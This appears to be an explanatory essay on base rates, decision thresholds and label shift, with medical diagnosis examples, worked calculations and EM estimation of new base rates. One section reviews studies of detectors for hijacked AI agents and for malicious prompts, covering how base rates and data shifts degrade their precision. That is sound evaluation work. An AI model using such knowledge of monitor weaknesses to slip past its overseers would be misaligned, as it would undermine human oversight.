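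An observer can infer an evidence cutoff from the doctor's decisions. Dividing (1 − π)/π by that cutoff, where π is the base rate, gives how many times worse the doctor considers a miss than a false alarm. An observer who uses the wrong base rate gets this ratio wrong by the same factor as the prior odds. Here the true odds are 1 to 4 and the assumed odds are 1 to 49, so the factor is 12.25. The observer would infer a ratio between 41 and 343, while the right base rate would give one between 3.3 and 28. If the observer overestimates the base rate instead, the doctor will seem to care less about misses than they do.

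The mistake can be hard to notice because if the software uses the same wrong base rate to advise the doctor, the errors cancel out and its advice matches the doctor's decisions. If somebody then corrects the base rate to 20% but keeps the inferred c of 2.4% or less, even a low result, with a posterior of 3.4%, will be above the threshold. The software will recommend treating everyone, and the loss will rise from 0.042 to 0.08. In a clinic where the base rate really is 2%, the software will recommend treatment for middle and high results. The loss will be 0.0312, the same as if it had kept the old evidence cutoff, even though its posteriors are correct. Keeping c is therefore safe only if the observer inferred it with the base rate that the doctor was acting on.

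### Evidence from medicine

Researchers who build diagnostic software often raise the base rate themselves by adding extra positive cases to their training and test data. In *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI*, the artery took an unusual course in 37.7% of the researchers' own cases but only 6.0% of an external set meant to resemble normal practice. The model still found most of the positive cases in the external set, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct.

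Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of class frequencies on decisions more directly. They trained neural networks on 30 medical imaging tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy, and tested them on sets in which every class was equally common. They then sampled other images so that the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration generally got worse as the imbalance grew. On the 24 tasks with two classes, the cutoffs tuned on the balanced data were no longer the best.

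To correct this, the researchers recalibrated the networks' outputs using the new class frequencies, then chose the decision with the lowest expected cost. This gave the best decisions at every imbalance they tried and reduced expected cost by an average of 25% compared with leaving the outputs alone. It also worked when they supplied slightly inaccurate frequencies. But they counted both kinds of error as equally bad, so the 25% figure applies to c = 0.5, and the reduction might be different for a doctor with c = 0.1. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), the journal version of the study, reports that the new frequencies can also be estimated from the data.

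This kind of correction seems rare in practice. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers that used the same data and found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions.

Hospitals differ in more than their base rates. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that used the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, occurred in 2.2% to 7.1% of encounters, depending on the site. The score threshold that would catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis.

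The base rate alone can't explain this variation in scores. The share of sepsis cases above a given score depends only on how the model scores patients with sepsis, so if only the base rate had differed, the same cutoff would have caught 60% of cases at every site. A lower base rate alone would also have reduced the share of alarms that were correct, but that share was 20% at the site with the lowest rate and 13% at one where sepsis was more than twice as common. Every site had fine-tuned the model on its own patients, and Wong and colleagues also point to differences in how complex patients' illnesses were and whether sepsis began before or after admission. A hospital that borrowed another's cutoff could go badly wrong even if it corrected for the base rate.

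### Detectors of attacks and malicious prompts

Computer security is another field in which researchers often test detectors on data where the thing they are looking for is far more common than in real use. If a detector flags a share s of attacks and a share f of harmless cases, the share of its alarms that are correct, called its precision, is

πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that check the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that somebody has taken control of it. They audited eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None of the evaluations varied that share.

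They then tested several detectors themselves, with thresholds fixed on the training data. One, a logistic regression, flagged 77% of attacks and 19% of harmless sessions. Its AUROC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless session, was 0.879. About half of the test sessions were attacks, so by the formula about 80% of its alarms were correct. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, or 12.2 false alarms for each correct one. The AUROC would be the same, because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

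Precision also depended on what the harmless sessions were like. At the same 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% if all of them were ordinary and 3.9% if all were designed to be hard to tell from attacks. The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor in which a language model judges whether each action serves the user's request. With the monitor's own decision rule and an open model, precision at a 2% attack rate was 7.3% on one benchmark and 9.6% on another. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 it was 5.4% and 32%.

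Low precision doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong. Precision is the average posterior of the flagged cases, so reviewing all the logistic regression's alarms is better than reviewing none if a missed attack is at least 12.2 times as bad as a needless review, which it may well be. But whether the threshold is right depends on the cases just above it, whose posteriors are usually lower than the average. Someone who considers a missed attack exactly 12.2 times as bad would probably do better with a higher threshold than the researchers used, which would produce fewer alarms.

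When agents worked in new domains with unfamiliar tools, the detectors' old thresholds often produced far too many false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues reset the thresholds so that each detector flagged the same share of sessions as before. This reduced the logistic regression's false alarms, but another detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks at a 2% attack rate. Resetting a threshold controls the number of alarms but doesn't improve how the detector ranks sessions.

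The best threshold can also vary widely between sources of data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from the internal activations of language models. He used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, and tested the classifiers on each dataset after training them on the others. He judged thresholds by F1, which combines precision with the share of malicious prompts caught. The best threshold was 0.01 for two datasets and 0.73 for a third. Using the default of 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 17 and 8 percentage points on the first two, and by less than 1 on the third.

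The share of malicious prompts doesn't explain these differences. Malicious prompts made up 95% and 37% of the two datasets with the lowest best threshold, and 50% of the one with a best threshold of 0.73. If only the base rate had varied, the best threshold should have fallen steadily as malicious prompts became more common. Fomin's results show that thresholds can fail to carry over between datasets, but the prompts within each class evidently differed as well.

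Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, found a similar difference between two sets of harmful prompts. When a filter blocked every prompt that Jev gave at least a 0.5 probability of being harmful, a language model answered 0.4% of the prompts in one set and 7.5% in the other. In total, Jev blocked 698 of 720 harmful prompts and 24 of 250 harmless ones, so about 97% of the blocked prompts were harmful. If only 1% of prompts were harmful and the two blocking rates stayed the same, about 9% of the blocked prompts would be harmful. That estimate is probably too low for ordinary use, because the harmless prompts in the test came from a benchmark that measures excessive caution.

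A fixed threshold can make one classifier look better than another when it isn't. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), a new method for predicting diabetes seemed to improve F1 by 0.089 over an older one in a population where diabetes was more common, with both methods using a threshold of 0.5. The advantage disappeared when the older method used a threshold chosen on the source data.

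### When the tradeoff depends on the setting

All of these calculations assume that c is the same in both settings, which may not be true. Suppose that in the original setting, treating a healthy person was 1 unit worse than not treating them, and not treating an ill person was 9 units worse than treating them. In the target setting, each treatment also takes up a hospital bed that would be worth 1 unit to another patient. The two differences are now 2 and 8 units, which raises c from 0.1 to 0.2. The posterior for a high result is 19.7%, so the doctor should now treat nobody. An observer who assumed that c was still 0.1 would wrongly conclude that the doctor was too reluctant to treat.

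Such pressures can change quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, staff had 43% more alerts. If staff don't have time to answer them all, it makes sense to answer as many as they can, starting with the patients most likely to have sepsis. In that case it can be right to carry over a fixed number of cases, but only as an upper limit. A clinic in the target setting with room to treat 42% of its patients should still treat only the 6% with high results if treatment has no downsides beyond those in the original example.

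The harm an error does can also vary. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence against fraud that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 0.1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, 47.4% of its interventions are justified. Whether that is good enough depends on the intervention. Calling a customer back before a large transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking an ordinary phone call. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks may be more common, which changes the base rate instead of the threshold.

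Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, argue that hospitals should set different thresholds for different groups of patients. They suggest, for example, that early detection of pneumonia may be especially valuable for people already in hospital. They ran a diagnostic system on 15,786 routine chest X-rays. They lowered its threshold until raising sensitivity (the share of ill people flagged) by one more percentage point would have raised the share of all X-rays flagged by more than one percentage point. For fluid around the lungs, this gave thresholds of 0.009 for outpatients and 0.033 for inpatients.

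The criterion used to set these thresholds doesn't include the costs of errors, so the difference between them doesn't reflect a difference in values. It doesn't reflect the base rate, π, either. When the threshold falls, the share of X-rays flagged rises by π times the rise in sensitivity plus (1 − π) times the rise in the false-alarm rate. Whatever π is, that exceeds the rise in sensitivity exactly when the false-alarm rate is rising faster than sensitivity. The criterion therefore amounts to acting when the likelihood ratio is at least 1, as the Youden index does. The thresholds would have been the same if ill people's X-rays had looked the same in both groups and healthy people's had too. The condition was about half as common in outpatients (23.5% compared with 46.5%), which would be a reason for a higher threshold for outpatients if errors had the same costs in both groups.

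The lower threshold may still be right for outpatients if a miss is sufficiently worse than a false alarm. Compared with the manufacturer's setting, it raised sensitivity from 46.8% to 87.2% but lowered the share of healthy people correctly cleared from 98.0% to 69.3%. For every 1,000 outpatients, that means about 95 more correct findings and 220 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. These figures come from only 200 expert-checked outpatient X-rays.

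A difference in costs can justify a different threshold, but it justifies keeping the old evidence cutoff only if it offsets the change in the base rate. In the three-result example, treating patients with middle results at a base rate of 2% is right only for someone who thinks a miss is at least 41 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who defends the old cutoff in the new clinic has to explain why that ratio, which was 9 in the old clinic, is now more than four times as high.

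## Label shift and other kinds of population change

Correcting the posteriors for a new base rate gives the right answers only if ill people and healthy people produce the same evidence as before. They do in the three-result example, but real populations can differ in other ways, as the hospitals with different sepsis scores did. Some of these differences require a different correction or none at all.

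### Which part of the distribution stays fixed

As before, X is the evidence about a case and Y is whether the case has the condition. There are two ways to break down their joint distribution, P(X, Y):

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

P(Y) is the base rate, and P(X | Y) is how often each class produces each piece of evidence. P(X) is how common each piece of evidence is overall, and P(Y | X) is the posterior. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, so a given piece of evidence leads to the same posterior as before but turns up more or less often. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses the term concept shift for cases where P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) both change and neither P(Y)P(X | Y) nor P(X)P(Y | X) has a factor that can be relied on to stay fixed.

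| Kind of change | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | P(X \| Y), the evidence each class produces | An epidemic makes an illness more common but leaves its symptoms unchanged |
| Covariate shift | P(Y \| X), the posterior for each piece of evidence | More people smoke, but the risk of lung disease at each level of smoking is unchanged |
| Concept shift | Neither | A new strain of an illness produces different symptoms |

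As the examples suggest, which kind of shift is more plausible depends on the direction of causation. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, assume that the process by which a cause produces its effect doesn't depend on how common the cause is. If an illness causes symptoms, there is no reason to expect an epidemic to change each patient's symptoms, so label shift is plausible. If the evidence causes the condition, as smoking causes lung disease, covariate shift is more plausible.

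It isn't always obvious whether the image causes the label or the other way around. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing an image would have changed its label. Editing a photograph of a mole can't change a biopsy result, so when the label comes from a biopsy, the disease causes the image. But the image causes the label if a dermatologist diagnoses the mole from the photograph, because an edit could change the diagnosis. A radiologist's report is harder to classify, because the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the scan.

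Which probabilities change also depends on how people are selected into the population. Castro and colleagues explain that selecting people by their evidence leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, selecting them by their condition leaves P(X | Y) unchanged, and selecting them by both can distort both. A clinic can therefore face covariate shift even though illness causes test results.

### Why the kind of shift decides the remedy

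Suppose an observer in the target setting sees only test results, of which 68.8% are low, 25.1% middle and 6.1% high. In the source setting, the shares were 58%, 26% and 16%. One explanation is the label shift in the original example, where the base rate fell from 20% to 2%.

Another possibility is that the clinic serves the same kind of people as before, but a nurse now sends about 68% of those with high results and 19% of those with middle results straight to hospital. The people who remain have the same mix of results as under the label shift. But because the nurse selected people only by their results, a person with a middle result is still as likely to be ill as before.

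| Result | Share of people in the target setting | Chance of illness under label shift | Chance of illness under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Middle | 25.1% | 2.4% | 23.1% |
| High | 6.1% | 19.7% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 12.7% |

Under covariate shift, the old posteriors are still correct, so the doctor, whose c is 0.1, should keep treating patients with middle or high results. Under label shift, the doctor should treat only patients with high results. Mistaking either shift for the other increases the loss. Keeping the old rule under label shift multiplies the loss by about 2.6, as in the original example. Treating only patients with high results under covariate shift raises the loss per case from 0.042 to 0.075.

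The rule stays the same under covariate shift even though the base rate has fallen from 20% to 12.7%. The lower base rate raises the evidence cutoff from 0.44 to 0.76, but the likelihood ratios rise too. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, shows that covariate shift keeps the product of the prior odds and the likelihood ratio constant for every piece of evidence. Here the prior odds have fallen by a factor of 1.7, so every likelihood ratio has risen by the same factor. The middle result's likelihood ratio has risen from 1.2 to 2.06, which still exceeds the cutoff.

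### Why unlabelled data can't settle the question

The two explanations predict identical test results, so collecting more results won't help the observer choose between them. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, points out more generally that nobody can tell from unlabelled cases alone whether covariate shift, label shift or something in between has occurred. Estimates made under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously, and he recommends choosing between the assumptions on causal grounds.

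Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a version of this for methods that return a list of plausible labels for each case. The lists must include the true label for a fixed share of every class. The proof constructs two target populations with the same evidence. In one, a particular class occurs only in one region of the evidence. In the other, it also occurs in a second region, where the classifier rates it less plausible. A method that uses no labels from the target must produce the same lists for both populations. If those lists meet the requirement in both, they must be longer than necessary in one. The proof allows any kind of shift, and Han and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out guarantees for someone who can justifiably assume label shift or covariate shift.

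A correct assumption about the shift may not be enough to adjust for it reliably. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, distinguishes three questions: whether the assumed family of shifts includes the true one, whether unlabelled cases are enough to identify it, and whether a limited sample is enough to estimate it accurately. In one simulation, where the assumptions were right and the unlabelled cases were informative, adjusting the predicted probabilities for the estimated shift shortened the ranges of likely outcomes by about 30%, and they still contained the true outcome about as often as intended. In other simulations, the same adjustment produced ranges or lists that missed the true outcome too often.

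A few true labels can distinguish label shift from covariate shift, which no number of unlabelled cases can do. If somebody checks whether 20 people with middle results are ill, they should expect to find about 0.5 ill under label shift and about 4.6 under covariate shift. The chance of finding nobody ill under covariate shift is only about 0.5%.

### Broader families of shift

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* that the ordinary label shift assumption fails in most practical applications. When a classifier moves from synthetic to real images, for instance, the two sets may have no images in common. They propose a weaker assumption, generalized label shift, which requires only that some summary of the evidence has the same distribution within each class in both settings. For example,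 two clinics might use machines that give different raw readings, but both sort the readings into low, middle and high. The three-way result is such a summary if the share of ill people who get each result is the same in both clinics, and the same is true for healthy people.

A useful summary is hard to find. One that gives every case the same value satisfies the definition but contains no information about who is ill. A popular approach in machine learning looks for a summary whose overall distribution is the same in both settings, but this causes errors when base rates differ. A classifier that used such a summary and made no mistakes in the source setting, where 20% of people are ill, would flag 20% of people in both settings. Only 2% are ill in the target setting, so it would wrongly flag at least 18% of people there.

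Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead reweight the source cases to reflect the target's base rate before matching the distributions. They prove that a perfect match guarantees generalized label shift if cases from different classes never have the same summary. But then the doctor can tell the condition from the summary with certainty, so the doctor's threshold hardly matters. The guarantee doesn't cover ambiguous results, for which the threshold matters most.

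He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, allow both the evidence and the condition to affect who ends up in a population. They imagine predicting people's health from their wealth with data from a hospital, where sick people and rich people are both overrepresented. A shift is factorizable if the ratio of the target frequency to the source frequency of each combination is the product of a factor for the evidence and a factor for the condition:

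P_target(x, y) / P_source(x, y) = U(x) × V(y).

Label shift is the special case where U is always 1, and covariate shift is the special case where V is always 1. For a condition that is either present or absent, a factorizable shift multiplies every likelihood ratio by the same number. That number is 1 under label shift, and under covariate shift it cancels the change in the prior odds.

He and colleagues trained a model to estimate both factors from unlabelled target cases. They acknowledge that such training can settle on ordinary covariate shift, with V fixed at 1, because that solution also fits the target evidence perfectly. To prevent this, they limited the number of values U could take. The method then performed almost as well as a model trained on target data, while methods that assumed covariate shift or label shift did no better than making no correction. But they tested it only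 on artificial data they had generated with a U of two values, one for rich people and one for poor people, so the restriction suited the problem.

*Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) proves that every factorizable shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. This makes the assumption easier to interpret and shows why it is too weak on its own. In the three-result example, the observer can begin with a label shift to any base rate, then add whatever covariate shift reproduces the observed results. For instance, a label shift from 20% to 11.1%, followed by a suitable covariate shift, gives a final base rate of 8.1% and a 13% chance of illness after a middle result, high enough to justify treatment. By starting with other label shifts, the observer can fit the same results with any final base rate above 0% and below 100%.

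One solution is to require that the covariate shift not change the base rate produced by the label shift. The likelihood ratios then stay the same, and Tasche shows that the ordinary label-shift correction for that base rate gives the correct posteriors. The correction can therefore be right even if the distribution of evidence within each class has changed, as long as the likelihood ratios haven't. In the example, only a base rate of 2% meets this requirement, but that is because the requirement rules out selection by the nurse, which changes the base rate without any label shift. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) gives conditions for a similar family with several classes. Among other things, every class must still occur in the target, and no class's distribution of evidence can be a weighted combination of the others'.

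The same analysis shows that if a summary retains everything in the evidence that bears on the condition, generalized label shift implies a factorizable shift that meets the requirement. Tasche therefore suggests that researchers may not need to search for the summary and could estimate the new base rate directly with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the posteriors and the base rate.

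He also gives an example where even pure label shift isn't enough to determine the answer. The quantity to predict can be any real number, but the evidence has only two possible values. Starting the algorithm from three different guesses produced three clearly different answers, all of which matched the observed evidence almost perfectly. A doctor who only wants to know whether people are ill, and has three possible results to work from, doesn't face this problem.

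### When the label is a decision

Data about people's decisions often don't record the truth. Even in the pneumonia example that Lipton and colleagues use to introduce label shift, the labels record whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia, not whether the patient had it. This difference doesn't matter if physicians always diagnose correctly. But if they diagnose mainly from the X-ray, then the X-ray causes the label, and the fact that diseases cause symptoms is no longer a reason to assume label shift.

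In the three-result example, label shift holds for true illness. Among ill people, 30% have a middle result in both settings. But suppose the records show only whom the doctor treated, and the doctor keeps the old rule in the target setting. Of 1,000 people in the source setting, the doctor treats 260 with middle results and 160 with high ones, so 62% of treated patients have a middle result. In the target setting, the doctor treats 251 and 61, so the share is 80%. Label shift fails for the decisions because the mix of results among treated patients differs between the settings.

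Covariate shift holds for the doctor's decisions instead, because the doctor always makes the same decision after the same result. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that covariate shift holds for any label that the evidence fully determines. If the doctor adapts to the new base rate and treats only high results, covariate shift fails as well. The share of treated patients who have a middle result then drops from 62% to zero, so the decisions undergo concept shift while true illness still undergoes label shift.

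A model trained to imitate the doctor in the source setting learns to recommend treatment for middle and high results, so it keeps the old evidence cutoff. Castro and colleagues similarly warn that models trained on radiologists' hand-drawn tumour outlines learn to reproduce the way the radiologists draw rather than the true anatomy.

Correcting this model for label shift doesn't help, because the correction estimates how common the model's positive class is, and here that class is "treated". The estimate for the target setting is 31%, the share of people the old rule would treat, while the base rate of illness is 2%. Someone who knew that the old rule treats 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy ones could find the base rate π by solving 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.312, which gives π = 2%. But they would need records of who was really ill to know those two percentages.

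Supplying the correct base rates doesn't solve the problem either, because the model predicts the probability of treatment, while the doctor's threshold applies to the probability of illness. Suppose the doctor was a little inconsistent and treated nine out of ten people with middle results, so the model gives such people a 90% probability of treatment. Multiplying the odds by 4/49, the correct adjustment for the odds of illness, lowers this to 42%. That is still far above the doctor's 10% threshold, although the true chance of illness is 2.4%.

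*Transfer Learning with Label Noise* (2017) finds that wrong labels distort corrections for label shift but not estimates of a change in P(X), which need no labels. Its analysis assumes that errors are equally likely whatever the evidence. The doctor's decisions, if treated as labels, violate this assumption, because every healthy person with a middle result counts as a positive case and no healthy person with a low result does.

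Sometimes the records contain the truth only for people who received a particular decision. Castro and colleagues point out that patients usually have a biopsy only if a visual examination has raised suspicion. If the doctor in the source setting confirms illness only in treated patients, the records will show 180 ill people among 420, a base rate of 43% instead of 20%. The posteriors for middle and high results will still be correct, because the doctor chose whom to treat based on their results. But the records will contain nothing about low results, so an observer who relies on these records can't put a lower bound on c.

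*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) addresses the related problem of predicting how well a model will perform in a new population under covariate shift when the source records include only some outcomes. One version of its method gives more weight to recorded cases whose evidence is more common in the target population, and divides by the probability that such a case would have a recorded outcome. That probability is zero for people with low results, so the weighting can't make up for their missing outcomes. Somebody would have to follow up some of the people the doctor sent home.

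## Estimating the new base rate with the EM algorithm

If label shift is a sound assumption, we can estimate the target setting's base rate from its test results alone, without knowing who is ill. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the standard method. It uses the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general procedure for estimating a quantity when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is whether each person is ill.

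Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* that the idea came from work on satellite images. They wanted to label each point on a map as forest, road, farmland or one of eight other kinds of land cover. The proportions of each kind differed so much between maps that a classifier trained on one didn't suit the next.

### Reweighting the old posteriors

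Suppose first that the new base rate is known. Let Pₛ and Pₜ be probabilities in the source and target settings, x a piece of evidence and y a class, such as "ill". Bayes' rule gives

Pₛ(x | y) = Pₛ(y | x) Pₛ(x) / Pₛ(y) and Pₜ(x | y) = Pₜ(y | x) Pₜ(x) / Pₜ(y).

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for the new posterior gives

Pₜ(y | x) = [Pₛ(x)/Pₜ(x)] × [Pₜ(y)/Pₛ(y)] × Pₛ(y | x).

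The first factor is the same for every class, so nobody has to estimate it: it is whatever makes the new posteriors add up to 1. For a person who is either ill or healthy and whose old posterior was p, the new posterior is

p′ = p(πₜ/πₛ) / [p(πₜ/πₛ) + (1 − p)(1 − πₜ)/(1 − πₛ)].

This is Elkan's conversion of the odds in another form, and it works for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's old posterior by the ratio of that class's new base rate to its old one, then scales the results to add up to 1.

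### Two alternating steps

The formula needs πₜ, which is unknown. But if the correct posteriors were known, πₜ would be too, because the base rate in a population is the average of its members' posteriors. EM gets around this circularity by starting with a guess, usually the source base rate, and repeating two steps:

1. Calculate each person's posterior from the formula, using the current estimate of the base rate.
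2. Take the average of these posteriors as the new estimate.

It stops when the estimate hardly changes.

In the three-result example, the first estimate for the target setting is the average of the old posteriors for low, middle and high results, weighted by the shares of people who now get each result:

0.688 × 3.4% + 0.251 × 23.1% + 0.061 × 75% = 12.7%.

With a base rate of 12.7%, the posterior falls to 14.9% for a middle result and 63.7% for a high one. Averaging the posteriors again gives a new base rate of 9.0%, and the two steps repeat.

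| Current estimate | Posterior, low | Posterior, middle | Posterior, high | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4% | 23.1% | 75.0% | 12.7% |
| 12.7% | 2.0% | 14.9% | 63.7% | 9.0% |
| 9.0% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 54.4% | 7.0% |
| 7.0% | 1.1% | 8.2% | 47.3% | 5.7% |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 2.0% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 19.7% | 2.0% |

The estimate converges on the true base rate, 2%. The doctor's c is still 0.1, and comparing it with the corrected posteriors gives the right rule, which is to treat only people with high results. The rule is already right after three rounds, because by then the estimate has fallen below 8.5%, the base rate below which a middle result no longer justifies treatment.

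Convergence is slow in this example. The estimate is 4.8% after five rounds, 3.1% after ten and still 2.3% after twenty. Close to the answer, each round removes only about 11% of the remaining error, because the test results leave so much doubt about who is ill. If every result showed for certain whether a person was ill, one round would be enough. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in their first experiment, but their classifier was right about 90% of the time on classes that were equally common in training. Five rounds may be too few for a weaker test.

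### Why there is a single best answer

EM looks for the base rate under which the observed results would have been most probable. Let Lₖ be the likelihood ratio of person k's result and q a candidate base rate. The probability of that result is proportional to 1 − q + qLₖ, so the logarithm of the probability of all the results is, apart from a constant,

ℓ(q) = Σ log[1 + q(Lₖ − 1)].

Its slope is

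ℓ′(q) = Σ (Lₖ − 1) / [1 + q(Lₖ − 1)].

As q rises, every term of the slope falls, except for people with Lₖ = 1, who contribute nothing. The curve therefore bends downwards everywhere (it is concave) and can't have a second, lower peak on which an algorithm might get stuck. A little algebra shows how EM climbs it. With N people, one round changes the estimate by

q(1 − q) × ℓ′(q)/N.

The estimate rises when the slope is positive, falls when it is negative and settles where the slope is zero.

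Saerens and colleagues warned in 2002 that EM might stop at a local maximum, though it never had in their simulations. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2020), Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar proved that the log-likelihood is concave for any number of classes, since it is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the new base rates. EM therefore reaches the global maximum, as would any standard method for maximising concave functions.

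If the estimated base rate is exactly 0 or 1, the factor q(1 − q) is zero and EM stays there whatever the data. Starting from a base rate strictly between 0 and 1 prevents this. Saerens and Decaestecker mention the problem, along with another researcher's finding that EM sometimes adjusts too far.

For two classes, the best estimate is unique as long as at least one person's result has a likelihood ratio L other than 1, though it may be 0 or 1. Tasche shows that it lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if the averages of L and 1/L over the new cases are both above 1. In the target setting, these averages are 1.13 and 5.03. If only 4.5% of people had high results, with low results making up the difference, the average of L would be about 0.94 and the best estimate would be 0. Even a population with no illness should produce more high results than that, because 5% of healthy people get one. With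 several classes, several estimates can tie for best. If two illnesses produce the same mix of results, the data determine how common they are together but not how common each is.

A unique answer can still be wrong, but Tasche proves that EM is Fisher consistent, meaning that it gives exactly the right answer when applied to a whole population instead of a sample. This holds under label shift and under the broader kind of shift in which only the likelihood ratios stay fixed. He credits Peters and Coberly with studying the same algorithm as early as 1976.

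Fisher consistency is a minimal requirement, but some plausible methods don't meet it. Xue and Weiss proposed one of these, CDE-Iterate, in 2009 as a counterpart to EM. It repeatedly sets the new base rate to the share of people whose posterior is above one half, whereas EM uses the average posterior. In the example, that share is at first the 6.1% of people with high results. At a base rate of 6.1%, however, a person with a high result has only a 44% chance of being ill, so nobody is counted in the next round and the estimated base rate falls to zero. Collecting more results wouldn't help. EM avoids this mistake because a person with a 44% chance of illness adds 0.44 of a case to its total.

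### Miscalibrated probabilities

EM worked fairly well in its first applications. Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on three medical data sets with 50 cases of each class, then applied them to test sets in which 20% of cases belonged to the rarer class. For diabetes, EM estimated that share at 24.8% on average, and adjusting the outputs raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% using the true base rates. For breast cancer, the average estimate was 18.0%, and accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.0%, compared with 92.6% using the true base rates. For liver disorders, the average estimate was 24.6%, and accuracy rose from 68.0% to 75.7%, compared with 79.1% using the true base rates.

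The estimates were less accurate at the extremes. On artificial data, using networks trained on equally common classes, EM estimated 14.7% when the true rate was 10%, and 85.6% when it was 90%. The researchers attributed these errors to the networks, whose outputs were biased towards the even split in their training data. When they cut the training set from 1,000 cases to 100, the networks' probabilities became less accurate and the estimate for a true rate of 20% rose from 22.0% to 24.9%.

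A small change to the three-result example shows how bad this can get. Suppose the software reports twice the correct odds of illness for every result, which gives 6.7%, 37.5% and 85.7% in the source setting. Its average prediction there is 27.3%, although only 20% of people are ill. If somebody runs EM on new patients from the same setting and enters 20% as the source base rate, the first round gives 27.3% and the estimate then climbs to about 41%, even though the true base rate is still 20%. In the target setting, the estimate settles at about 17.5% instead of 2%, so the software keeps recommending treatment for middle results.

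Alexandari and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to use the average prediction in the source setting as the source base rate, even when the true rate is known. They prove that, with enough data and no shift, EM returns the base rate it started from if and only if that rate equals the average prediction. Otherwise it estimates a shift when there was none. In the example, EM would start from 27.3% and correctly stay there in the source setting. In the target setting it would estimate about 7.0%, which is much better than 17.5% but still more than three times the true rate. With that estimate, a middle result would get a posterior of 10.7%, just high enough for the doctor to treat by mistake.

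The other remedy is to recalibrate the probabilities before running EM, using labelled cases from the source setting that the classifier wasn't trained on. The most popular technique, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by one number, T. That can correct a classifier that is generally too sure or too unsure of itself, because it moves all the probabilities towards one half or all of them away from it. It can't undo a doubling of the odds. The high result's odds have to fall from 6 to 3, which is closer to even, while the middle result's have to fall from 0.6 to 0.3, which is further from even. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a constant:

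new log odds = (old log odds)/T + b.

With T = 1 and b = −log 2, it restores the correct posteriors, and EM again gives 2%. With more than two classes, each class has its own constant, and the fitting procedure chooses the T and constants that maximize the probability of the held-out cases' true labels.

Many people had overlooked the need for such constants because of how they measured calibration. Alexandari and colleagues point out that the usual measure is based only on the probability of each case's most likely class. A rare illness is seldom the most likely explanation of a result, so its probabilities can be badly wrong without affecting the measure much.

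### The experiments of 2020

Alexandari and colleagues tested these remedies on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects in 10 or 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and photographs of retinas graded for damage from diabetes. They simulated label shift by resampling the test images. For some tests they drew the class shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the shares are. At 0.1 a few classes dominate, and at 10 all classes are fairly common.

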